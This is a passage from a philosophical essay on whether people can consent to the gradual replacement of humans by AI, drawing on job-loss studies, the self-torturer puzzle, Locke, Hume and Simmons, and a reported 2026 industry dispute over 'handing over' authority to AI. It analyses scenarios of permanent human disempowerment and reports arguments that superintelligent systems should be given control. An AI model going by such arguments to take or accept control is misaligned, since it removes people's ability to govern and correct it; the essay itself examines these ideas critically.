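Friis and Riley did not ask people about automating their own occupations, and earlier experiments suggest that this could matter. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine a company that was going to replace its staff with either new employees or robots. The whole project involved almost 2,000 participants in Europe and North America.

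*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67 percent of people who imagined watching from outside preferred that other humans, rather than robots, get the jobs, compared with only 40 percent of those who imagined losing their own job. In a further study, participants said how sad, angry or frustrated they would be, and their feelings reversed in the same way.

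The researchers explain this by self-worth. A worker who loses her job to another person may conclude that he is better than she is. She is less likely to make that comparison with a machine, and participants rated robots as less of a threat to their sense of who they were. They also rated robots as a greater threat to their economic future, presumably because a skill is hard to sell to any employer once a machine can do the same work. Self-worth seems to have mattered more when the job was their own.

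Every version of the scenario ended with someone out of work, and participants chose only who or what would take over, so these results do not mean that most people would accept losing their jobs to AI. The explanation may also be out of date, because in 2019 few people had used software that could write a persuasive essay. A journalist replaced by an AI system that writes better than she does may find the comparison harder to avoid than a warehouse worker replaced by a robotic arm.

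Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but some later work fits parts of the account. ScienceBlog's *AI Job Losses Trigger Different Spending Than Human Layoffs* describes five experiments in which people replaced by AI were drawn to status symbols, while those replaced by other humans were drawn to charitable giving. The researchers attribute this to AI threatening people's sense of control and human rivals threatening their sense of belonging. This fits Granulo and his colleagues' claim that the two kinds of replacement hurt in different ways, though it doesn't test whether people prefer one to the other.

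Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that he and his colleagues found significantly more negative conversations about mass layoffs caused by offshoring than about those caused by automation. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, an experiment with a representative American sample, people blamed a worker less for losing his job to technology than for losing it to another American, which made them more willing to support unemployment benefits for him. Fuchs suggested in a 2019 press release from the Technical University of Munich that employee representatives might also resist automation less than outsourcing.

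If so, automation may provoke little protest even if people don't approve of it, because those who lose their jobs feel less humiliated and the public has no rival group of workers to resent. Sympathy for the unemployed could still produce generous benefits, which would make the loss easier to bear but wouldn't give anyone a say in it.

### Telephone operators and the length of a career

AT&T automated its telephone exchanges in different American cities at different times, which lets researchers study who is harmed by real job losses. Surveys about imaginary losses can't show this. Feigenbaum and Gross linked census records to find out what had become of individual telephone operators ten years later, and compared them with similar women in cities that had not yet automated.

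Operators who were over 25 before the switch were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain. The switch made women of all ages who still worked about 10 points more likely to move to a lower-paying occupation. A 1933 government report followed 78 displaced operators for a year. By the end of it, 18 had other work with the telephone company and 33 had found jobs elsewhere. Many had spent time unemployed and were earning less than before.

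On average, operators left quickly anyway. AT&T's memos describe staff turnover of up to 40 percent a year. At that rate, only 22 percent of the women working when the company began a three-year preparation for a switch would still have been there when it happened. But some women had made a career of the job. In cities without a switch, operators over 25 were far more likely than younger ones to be in the same job ten years later, so they had the most to lose.

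Delay didn't necessarily help the operators. The Massachusetts mill towns of Lawrence and Lowell are ten miles apart, but Lawrence switched in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939. If twin sisters had both been 20-year-old operators in 1924, one in each town, the Lawrence sister would have lost her job at an age when women could readily become typists. The Lowell sister could have earned wages as an operator for another fourteen years, but would then have lost her job at 34, in the age group that suffered most.

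A company can avoid dismissing workers if it stops hiring and waits for its existing staff to leave or retire. Few careers last more than about forty years, so a company that spreads the replacement over that period need not dismiss anyone. Stretching it to three hundred years would give existing workers no further protection. AT&T's slow conversion still put women out of work, because the company usually converted a whole town at once.

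After mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, the next generation of young women did well because other employers wanted them. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women had more trouble finding other work in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had weakened demand. The switches couldn't do the clerical work that many of these women took up, such as typing letters. AI systems can already do much of it, so slow replacement by AI might protect today's workers but leave their children with fewer jobs to move into.

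### Layoffs and fears about AI

The evidence doesn't yet show which generation AI will hurt more. AI agents can carry out tasks with many steps, such as booking and paying for a trip, and some companies give AI as a reason for cutting staff. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites Cisco, a supplier of networking equipment, which announced 4,000 job cuts to focus on AI. The announcement doesn't mean that AI is doing those 4,000 jobs, since a company may also cut staff to pay for new investments. Across the United States, employment and wages grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations to which AI seems most applicable. But the most capable agents arrived after that period, and an occupation can grow while firms within it stop hiring beginners.

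Frank Nagle, a research scientist at the initiative, thinks cutting entry-level jobs is a serious mistake. He bases this on a study of more than 187,000 software developers who used an AI coding assistant, and thinks junior staff are likely to get the best results from AI. If companies cut these jobs anyway, the telephone pattern will reverse. Experienced workers will keep their jobs, and the harm will fall on young people who never get a first one. People could easily mistake this change for a painless one, because nobody would be dismissed.

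GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polls, found that a minority of people across countries feared that AI would replace them in their own jobs, while most people in North America and Europe did not. This should affect how we interpret the 58 percent in Friis and Riley's survey, because someone who thinks her own job is safe can approve of automating other people's without expecting to lose anything herself.

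### What people think about extinction

People are warier when asked about AI with general human-level abilities. In a YouGov poll, 43 percent of Britons thought such AI would make society worse and 26 percent thought it would make society better, though they were judging a society that still included humans.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) provides the best evidence on how people judge the end of humanity. It studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, using an adapted version of Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but most didn't share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad, meaning that the step from near-extinction to extinction matters more than the step from peace to near-extinction.

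Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate death and suffering. In support of this, more participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when the catastrophe did less direct harm to people, or when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences.

The result about direct harm matters for slow replacement, which might do no direct harm at all. It suggests that a peaceful end could make people pay more attention to the loss of the future, but not that they would find a peaceful end worse. Suppose a man scores outcomes from 0 for no loss to 100 for the worst possible. He gives 90 to a war that kills nearly everyone and 100 to one that kills everyone, a difference of 10. He then scores a decline in which nobody dies early but people have fewer children, giving it 5 if a small population remains and 40 if nobody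 does. The difference is now 35, so he finds extinction uniquely bad in the peaceful case, but he still much prefers peaceful extinction to extinction by war.

Participants also found extinction uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future, so they seem to care how good the future would be. They might have wanted humans to live in the utopia, or they might just have wanted it to exist, which could encourage a successionist, since happy artificial beings could have a utopia too. We can't tell which, because participants chose only between a future with people and none. Only a question about successors could settle this, and no later survey of the public seems to have asked whether artificial or posthuman successors would make human extinction acceptable.

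In July 2021, Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophy students and professors to take a survey of about fifty questions. In the invitation, Torres asked whether it would matter if a new species replaced us or if extinction were entirely voluntary. No results appear to have been published, and they would have been hard to interpret because the participants were self-selected and some questions were unclear. One reader pointed out that "a world without humanity would be good" could mean that such a world has some value, or that it would be better than a world with us in it. Another could only answer "neither agree nor disagree" to many questions because they required predictions that nobody could make.

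None of these studies directly varied the pace of replacement. Friis and Riley varied how capable AI was, Granulo and his colleagues varied who or what took the job, and Schubert and his colleagues varied the victims, the harm and the future at stake. AT&T's conversions happened at different times in different places, but the census recorded what work women did, not whether they had accepted the change.

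Researchers could ask one group about a replacement of humanity that takes five years and another group about one that takes three hundred, with nobody dying early in either. If both began today, participants might prefer the slow one only out of self-interest, because they would expect to live through all of the fast one but only the beginning of the slow one. Setting both a thousand years from now would remove that difference.

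## Whether accepting each step is consenting to the whole

Friis and Riley asked people which occupations they would automate, but not whether they would automate all of them together. A woman could sincerely approve of AI file clerks, AI transport planners and AI biostatisticians and, without contradicting herself, be horrified by a world in which hardly anyone had a job. It is harder to say whether others could treat her separate approvals as consent to that world.

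### A dial that only goes up

Philosophers have studied this problem most closely in the case of a single person. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that runs an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting and get $10,000, but he may never turn it down. The current rises so little each time that he can't feel the difference.

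Every week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial, since he will feel the same and be $10,000 richer. If he turns it every week, after about nineteen years he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. He can't claim ignorance, because at the start of each week he can try other settings, including 1,000, before the dial goes back to where it was, and he knows that the offers will keep coming.

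The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* places the case in a large family of problems in which someone makes choices that each seem to serve her well but together serve her badly. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, gives the example of a doughnut shop on the way to the train. One more doughnut never makes a noticeable difference to his weight, however many he has already eaten, but eating one every day would.

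### Where the self-torturer goes wrong

The orthodox answer in decision theory is that some of the turns are mistakes. Suppose the $10 million adds 100 units to the man's well-being and the pain at setting 1,000 subtracts 300. On average, each turn adds 0.1 units and subtracts 0.3, so the turns can't all be worth taking.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, explain why he might think they were. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, setting 1,000 would be as painless as setting 0. At least one turn must therefore change how he feels, though perhaps only by changing the odds of discomfort. He might feel slight discomfort 18 percent of the time at setting 10 and 19 percent of the time at setting 11. When people compare options, they often ignore a feature on which the options look alike. Each week the man ignores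 the difference in pain and considers only the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person would change some of these preferences on seeing where they lead.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that this answer gets isolated choices wrong. They describe Barry, whose bad back hurts as much as one of the dial's higher settings would. Some researchers make him a one-time offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems perfectly reasonable. But if Barry may accept, it is hard to see why the self-torturer would be mistaken to accept an equally small increase in pain merely because more offers will follow.

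Their own solution is that the self-torturer goes wrong over the whole series without going wrong on any one occasion. They call a life fairly free of pain a vague project, meaning that no single act completes or ruins it. Writing a book is also a vague project. An author can read one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon and still finish the book, but if she always reads one more, she won't finish it, and she will have acted irrationally over the year even if she didn't on any single afternoon. Similarly, the self-torturer's aim requires him to stop while the pain is tolerable, so he is permitted to refuse the money at some point, even though taking it would look better that week.

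In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that this solution fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. But all of these philosophers agree that the man shouldn't end up at 1,000, and none thinks that a good reason for each turn adds up to a good reason for the whole series.

### Whether to fix a stopping point in advance

An obvious remedy is to choose a stopping point at the start, say 300, and stick to it. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan still binds someone who correctly foresaw all the relevant facts when he made it. The philosopher Michael Bratman adds that when the man reaches 300, he should ask what will happen if he goes on. He would have no better reason to stop at 301 or 302, so he can expect to continue to 1,000 and regret it.

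Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is too strict to require someone to stop exactly where she planned. Suppose she plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. She has more money and feels no different, so it is hard to call her irrational. They think a rational person can stop in time without having chosen the exact point, just as people stop browsing the web early enough to finish a memo.

White objects to plans for another reason. A man who never makes a plan and ends up at 1,000 hasn't broken one, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White therefore judges him by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted it. By this standard, a country that never set a limit on handing power to AI systems could still exceed the limit it should have set.

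A fixed limit is more useful to a country than to the self-torturer. He alone controls the dial, so he can wait and use his judgment. In a country, ministers, companies and voters each control a small part of what happens, and they may disagree about when to stop. A limit that everybody knows in advance gives them a common stopping point, even if a slightly different limit would have worked as well, and anyone who wants to go further has to say so.

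What people remember and expect also matters. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets every earlier turn, blames his pain on an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in the same agony as the ordinary self-torturer, but nobody could reasonably call him irrational. A three-hundred-year replacement might resemble his case if each generation knew little about the steps before it and didn't expect many more. Good records and forecasts would put people in the position of the ordinary self-torturer, who knows enough to stop.

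### What the self-torturer agreed to

One could argue that the self-torturer consented to his agony, since he was competent, nobody forced him, and he knew what the highest setting felt like. If he complained, the doctors could fairly reply that he had turned the dial himself every time.

But he only ever chose between one setting and the next. In the first week he accepted setting 1 instead of 0, in the second 2 instead of 1, and so on up to 1,000 instead of 999, when 0 was no longer on offer. He never had to choose between 1,000 and 0, and if he had, he would have chosen 0. He is responsible for ending up at 1,000, but he never agreed to give up life at 0 in exchange for life at 1,000.

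He is harmed mainly because he can't turn the dial down. If he could return to 0 by refunding the money, he would do so, having lost only some time and endured some discomfort. The speed matters less. At one turn a minute, he would reach 1,000 in under seventeen hours, for the same apparent reasons at every turn. Going slowly helps him mainly because of the weekly trial, when he can feel 0 again and compare it with his current setting. Without the trial, a slow schedule might be worse than a fast one, because he could forget what it was like to have no pain.

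### A thousand separate choices

The self-torturer at least took every step himself, but AI systems are more likely to replace humans through the decisions of many people, each of whom controls only a few of the steps.

Suppose each person in a community of 1,000 can hand one task to an AI system. Anyone who does so gains 3 units of well-being, perhaps from having more time or money. Each handover also takes 0.01 units from everyone in the community, including the person who makes it, because human skills decline slightly and institutions depend slightly less on people.

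If *k* other people have handed over their tasks, a woman who keeps hers is at −0.01*k*. If she hands it over, she is at 3 − 0.01(*k* + 1). She does better by 2.99 if she hands it over, however many others do. The same is true of everyone else. But if all 1,000 people hand over their tasks, each gains 3 and loses 10, and ends up at −7.

| People who hand over a task | Result for each of them | Result for each other person | Total for the community |
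|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.99 | −0.01 | −7 |
| 100 | +2 | −1 | −700 |
| 300 | 0 | −3 | −2,100 |
| 1,000 | −7 | nobody is left | −7,000 |

Until 300 people have handed over their tasks, those who have done so are better off than when they started, and they may sincerely recommend doing the same. After that, everybody is worse off than at the start, but the remaining people still gain by handing over theirs. The last holdout is at minus 9.99, and handing over her task raises her to minus 7.

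Now suppose the community votes on whether everyone or nobody should hand over a task. All 1,000 people vote against the change, because minus 7 is worse than 0. Each would still accept her own handover, but not the other 999, which leave her 9.99 worse off. Nobody is confused, and nobody's preferences run in a circle as the self-torturer's do. The thousand acceptances come from different people, none of whom accepts the whole change.

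The community could also have rejected the change one step at a time. If everyone voted on each handover separately, the first proposal would give one person 2.99 and take 0.01 from each of the other 999, so it would lose 999 to 1. The harm comes from letting one person make a decision that takes something from everybody, and it would arise in the same way if all 1,000 people each made that decision on the same morning.

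Spreading the handovers over many years would let people watch the losses grow, but anyone who still had a task to hand over would gain 2.99 by doing it, even if she understood exactly what was happening. The community therefore needs an agreement it can enforce, and slow change helps if people use the time to reach one.

A vote for a package can also be misleading, because people may vote for it without wanting every part. Suppose a government offers AI medicine, worth 10 to each citizen, only with AI courts, which make each citizen worse off by 4. Everyone votes for the package, which is worth 6, although everyone would prefer the medicine alone. A fair vote on replacement by AI would therefore have to show people the total and let them choose some parts and refuse others.

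### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Someone might answer that people consent to the whole simply by taking part. John Locke made a similar claim about governments in *Second Treatise of Government*. He believed that only consent could make a free person subject to a government, but few people have expressly given it. He therefore argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether by owning land, lodging somewhere for a week or travelling on the highway. By analogy, a man who asks an AI system to book his flights would be consenting to a society in which AI systems do such things.

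Even if we accept the analogy, this consent is limited. Locke says the obligation to obey the government "begins and ends with the enjoyment" of the land, so a landowner who has consented only tacitly may give up his land and join another country. Only an express promise makes him a permanent member. Locke also thinks that nobody can consent to become a slave, because people don't have that power over their own lives. If even a signed contract can't create slavery, booking a flight could hardly count as consent to a permanent loss of human control.

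Locke knew that most people don't remember consenting to anything. He explains that they consent one at a time as they come of age, "and not in a multitude together", so nobody notices. David Hume draws the opposite conclusion in *Of the Original Contract*. He finds it strange that everyone is supposed to have performed an act that hardly anyone is aware of, and argues that we can infer consent from someone's behaviour only if that person believes the matter depends on their choice.

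Hume argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no more choice about staying in his country than a man carried onto a ship in his sleep has about staying aboard. He was answering the suggestion that people who dislike their government can leave. A worker whose employer, bank and doctor all rely on AI systems is in a similar position if she can't find others that don't.

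Hume thought the truest tacit consent was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The equivalent for AI would be someone who compares a town run by people with one run by AI systems and moves to the second. Slow replacement may keep both kinds of town in existence for longer, which would give some people more time to consent in this way before AI systems run every town and nobody can.

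Hume wouldn't have found much consent in fast replacement either. He thought most governments began with conquest or usurpation, and that a usurper succeeds by giving his opponents no time to assemble and no way to find out how many they are. He pointed out that even in the Revolution of 1688, which the English liked to think rested on consent, a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million.

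*Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis, 2017) defends a more modest version of Locke's view, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption, which evidence can overturn, that someone has actually consented. On this view, using AI might create a presumption that the user approves of its spread. But most Americans said in 2026 polling that AI development was moving too fast, and many of them presumably use it. Their answers are the kind of evidence that should overturn the presumption.

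### When silence counts as consent

The political philosopher A. John Simmons agrees that silence can express real consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a chairman who proposes moving the next board meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have consented to the change just as much as if they had said yes, because the situation meets five conditions:

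- It is clear that the chairman is asking for consent, and the members know this.
- There is a definite period in which they can object, and they know how to do so.
- They know when it will be too late to object.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting won't have terrible consequences for them.

Members' silence would not count as consent if they could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman had objectors dismissed and imprisoned. Mere nervousness about speaking up wouldn't prevent silence from counting as consent.

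Fast replacement makes it more obvious that there is something to decide. If AI systems were going to take over a country's courts, banks and ministries within five years, most people would see that this was more than a software upgrade. When replacement is slow, a customer choosing between a human financial adviser and a cheaper AI one thinks about the fee. She has no idea that anyone might later treat her choice as agreement to a world run by AI systems.

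Slow replacement gives people plenty of time to object, but there may be no definite period for objections. Over three hundred years, there may be no day when anyone asks for them and no date after which silence counts as consent. A five-year replacement could have both if a government announced its plans and asked for objections before going ahead, but it could also have neither. AT&T gave people years of notice before it converted a telephone exchange, but telling people about a decision doesn't amount to asking whether they object.

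In a slow replacement, objecting is easy at first and gets harder. Early on, a bank customer who refuses to deal with an AI system waits a few more minutes for a human clerk. Once the clerks have gone, refusing may mean doing without a bank account. In a fast replacement, people would reach this point within a few years and have less time to build alternatives. Voting and petitioning may still be easy in both cases, but they count as ways of objecting only if somebody will take notice of the result.

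The personal burden can grow in the same way, from a small inconvenience to the loss of a career. Simmons doubts that a state could turn residence into consent by formally offering everyone the choice to leave. Even if the state helped poor people to move, most people would lose their homes, families and friends by leaving. If AI systems were taking over everywhere, people who objected would have nowhere to move to.

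Slow replacement may therefore never meet all five conditions at once. Objecting becomes difficult before most people realise there is anything to object to. Fast replacement could meet the conditions only if it began with a pause for a real decision, like the referendum on a trial year of AI government. A slow replacement could include the same kind of decision every ten years.

Simmons requires consent to be intentional, but perhaps it's enough that someone could reasonably be expected to know what her silence means, even if she wasn't paying attention. A board member who was daydreaming when the chairman spoke would then count as consenting, but the customer who chose the cheaper adviser still wouldn't, because nobody had told her that her choice meant anything more than that.

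Taking part can matter morally in other ways. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though she never agreed to them, because it would be unfair to enjoy the game and ignore its rules. People who benefit from AI might similarly owe something to those it leaves worse off. But Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the man has received a benefit without accepting it. The same is true of patients whose treatment improves because their hospital started using AI systems without asking them. And a duty to pay one's share for an AI service does not give AI systems permission to take over everything else.

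### Whether anyone has a right to veto the total

Defenders of gradual replacement can reply that these standards would condemn most of modern life. Nobody held a vote on printing, cars or the telephone. They spread because one person after another chose to use them, and people who disliked the overall result had no right to forbid it. If all 1,000 people in the community had a veto, one of them could block a change that helped the other 999. Defenders can add that slow steps give people more chances to refuse. The self-torturer has a thousand chances to stop, while someone who must choose between 0 and 1,000 has only one.

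This reply is right that separate choices can lead to a good result. Suppose each handover still brings 3 units to the person who makes it but takes only 0.002 from everybody. If all 1,000 people do it, each gains 3 and loses 2, and a vote on the whole would pass unanimously. It would be perverse to prevent the change merely because nobody had held the vote.

However, the reply shows at most that a change can be permissible without consent. Hume held a similar view about governments. He called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it was so rare that there had to be others. A defender who gives this reply has to argue that replacement by AI would turn out well or treat people fairly, and can't also claim that people have agreed to it.

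Locke suggests one way to tell when separate choices are enough. He thinks any number of people may form a political community without asking everyone else, because this leaves the others as free as they were before. Some uses of AI are similar. If a couple let an AI system plan their holiday, their neighbours are still free to plan their own.

Some choices gradually leave other people with worse options. When a few people in a town buy cars, the buses keep running for everyone else. As more people buy them, the bus company loses passengers and cuts routes, shops move to the edge of town, and eventually a family that would rather take the bus has to buy a car. Each purchase was voluntary, but the earlier ones left later buyers with worse options. The number of cars therefore doesn't prove that people preferred life with cars, since it includes the car bought by that family.

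The community could deal with such effects by charging people for the harm they do to others. In the original example, each handover does 9.99 of harm in total to the other 999 people. Charging that amount would turn the gain of 2.99 into a loss of 7, and nobody would hand over a task. In the version where the harm is 0.002 per person, the charge would be 1.998. Each person would still gain 1 from her own handover, so everyone would go ahead. The community could then let people choose separately without giving anybody a veto. But nobody knows how much one more automated job weakens human influence, so any charge would be a guess.

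The argument that slow steps give people more chances to refuse works better for the self-torturer than for the community. If he stops at 40, he avoids all the pain above 40. A woman in the community can refuse only her own handover. By refusing, she reduces her possible loss of 10 units by only 0.01 and forgoes a gain of 3 units. Smaller steps give her no more control over what the other 999 people do, but regular votes on whether the whole community should continue would give her some.

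The defenders' reply therefore succeeds if people who don't take part stay about as well off as before or are compensated for their losses, and if people can still act together to reverse the change should they dislike the overall result. Much role replacement could meet these conditions, whether it happens fast or slowly. Permanent disempowerment can't, because people would no longer have the power to reverse it, and neither can species replacement, because no people would be left.

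## Whose consent counts, and whether later approval can replace it

If people's separate choices can't authorise permanent disempowerment or species replacement, someone would have to agree to either on everyone's behalf, and it isn't clear who could. If the change takes three hundred years, most of the people who would live through it don't exist yet.

### Who could consent for humanity

Informed consent comes from medicine, where a doctor treats one patient at a time and can leave a patient untreated if she refuses. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that the idea doesn't carry over to decisions about whole groups. Engineers planning a chemical plant can't list everyone it might harm. If all those people had a veto, hardly anyone could build anything. Consent also only lets people accept or reject somebody else's plan, while those who will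 live near a plant may reasonably want to help shape it.

Requiring unanimity would give each of 8.3 billion people a veto, which makes agreement hopeless. A veto also favours whatever happens by default. AI companies keep building more capable systems unless someone stops them, so if a pause required everyone's agreement, one chief executive could prevent it.

A majority vote avoids deadlock, but people can tolerate losing one mainly because there will be another. Suppose 51 percent vote to transfer power to AI systems permanently, and a year later 2 percent of voters change from yes to no. A majority now opposes the transfer but cannot undo it. A simple majority therefore seems too low a threshold for a decision that no later majority can reverse.

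Governments decide on most collective risks for their citizens. But the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, contain only about a fifth of humanity, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections. Even an elected parliament may lack the authority to consent for its citizens. Locke thought a legislature couldn't hand its power to anyone else, because the people had appointed it to make laws, not legislators. By that principle, a parliament could use an AI system to draft laws but couldn't let one replace it.

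A right to opt out lets people refuse for themselves without stopping everyone else. This works well for many cases of role replacement. A hospital, for example, can keep a human doctor for patients who want one. Opting out works badly for disempowerment, because if AI systems ran a country's army and power grid, a self-governing town there would stay independent only as long as those systems left it alone.

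Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, suggests treating new technologies as experiments on society, because nobody can know all their effects beforehand. His 2016 framework requires approval from a democratically legitimate body, but not every individual's consent. Among other conditions, the people in the experiment must be able to influence it, stop it and withdraw from it, and the organisers must scale it up gradually and avoid locking anyone in.

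This seems the most workable proposal, and it gives a reason to go slowly, since people can learn from each stage before starting the next. A trial year of AI government could meet van de Poel's conditions, but permanent disempowerment couldn't at any speed, because nobody could stop it or withdraw.

All these procedures except opting out assume that people can decide together. For Chin and colleagues, one way a group can lose control is by being unable to choose goals together. Humanity has arguably never been able to choose its goals this way. That explains why nobody can consent on its behalf, but it doesn't give whoever acts first the right to decide.

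### The dispute of November 2026

People who build AI have begun to argue about this in public. In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he calls the "silent consensus". This is the AI industry's expectation that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In an essay based on the lecture, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, he imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand management over to the AI.

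*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Mills cites people familiar with internal discussions and doesn't say how many employees hold this view. These employees argue that once AI can prevent disasters and cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should prefer once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

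Executives at rival companies had already been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, arguing that people shouldn't give up self-determination even if an autocrat made better and faster decisions. Castro (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek) that Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

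Mills quotes earlier remarks by Amodei that fit both accounts of his view. In February he said that people will want to leave decisions to AI when lives or safety depend on them. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with what Amodei has said publicly for years. He thinks the more serious problem is that no AI company has a better plan than a handover. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

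The executives disagree less than the headlines suggest. They all say that people should govern, while selling systems that do more and more of people's work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* points out that Amodei accepts that AI systems building their own successors may need limits but doesn't say where those limits should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

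Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for developing a cancer drug, but drafting regulations and deciding who gets parole are both tasks and parts of government. A country could hand such tasks to AI one at a time without anyone deciding to hand over government. Amodei also says there should be no single decision-maker, with some choices left to society and others to government. That makes a dictator less likely, but many people making separate decisions can still hand over more than any of them chose.

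None of these executives has explained how most people would come to agree. After three weeks in San Francisco, Ruxandra Teslo described in *Handing over humanity* (2026) a future in which people live comfortably but no longer choose where their civilisation is going. Teslo finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity would play. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrives. By Hume's standard, even this man hasn't consented to the future he is helping to build, because he doesn't believe it depends on his choice.

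*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* goes further, arguing that a democratic process would start with whether to build such a technology at all, whereas AI companies ask the public only how they should adjust it. The essay accepts that individuals may hand particular decisions to machines, but objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone.

Polling suggests that Americans would say no to the futures that AI companies describe as success. In *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Teslo reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 American adults about these futures, not about disasters.

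| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

An imaginary button is easy to push, and some respondents might change their minds if stopping AI meant giving up a treatment they needed. The survey also covers only Americans, who are 4 percent of humanity. But its results make it very hard to argue that Americans have already agreed to a handover, whether by a majority or through their government.

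### People nobody can ask

At today's birth rate, 650 million people would be born during a five-year replacement. More than nine-tenths of the people affected would be alive at the start, so someone could in principle ask them first. Over three hundred years, there would be 39 billion births, and fewer than a fifth of the people affected would be alive at the start. That share would be larger if birth rates fell, but in most slow scenarios the majority would still be born too late to be asked.

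People can't consent before they exist, but others can look after their interests. Parents consent to operations on their babies, and Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. But anyone deciding for later generations has to consider what those generations will want, which will depend partly on the decision itself. Descendants may grow up valuing self-government if people keep control, or finding it tedious if people hand control to AI.

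Kulveit thinks that people alive today have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all future people. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he allows that some later humanity might choose a handover, but he wants people to become much wiser first, both individually and collectively. Keeping humanity in charge also imposes a choice on later people, but they could still decide to hand over, whereas no one could reverse an extinction. This is a good argument for waiting, though some people would die during the delay of diseases that AI might have cured.

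Another approach is to work out what people would agree to under better conditions. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition". Under this proposal, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In the podcast episode *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects that Yudkowsky didn't properly consider humanity's consent. The host, Liron Shapira, answers that consent is already part of the idea.

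Elmore is right about people who are alive. If a patient is awake, his surgeon must ask him before operating, even if she correctly predicts that he would agree. For people who don't exist yet, a prediction is the best anyone can do. It gives us a reason to think that a decision would be good for them, but even an accurate prediction is not their consent.

### When nobody is worse off

Suppose a woman born two hundred years into the slow replacement complains that her ancestors gave away control of the world. She can't say that this made her worse off, because she would almost certainly never have existed if they had kept it. This is the non-identity problem, and it applies to nearly everyone born long after the handover began.

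A woman who is thirty when fast replacement begins can complain that it harmed her, since she would have existed either way. Far fewer people can make this complaint about slow replacement, so it might seem less objectionable.

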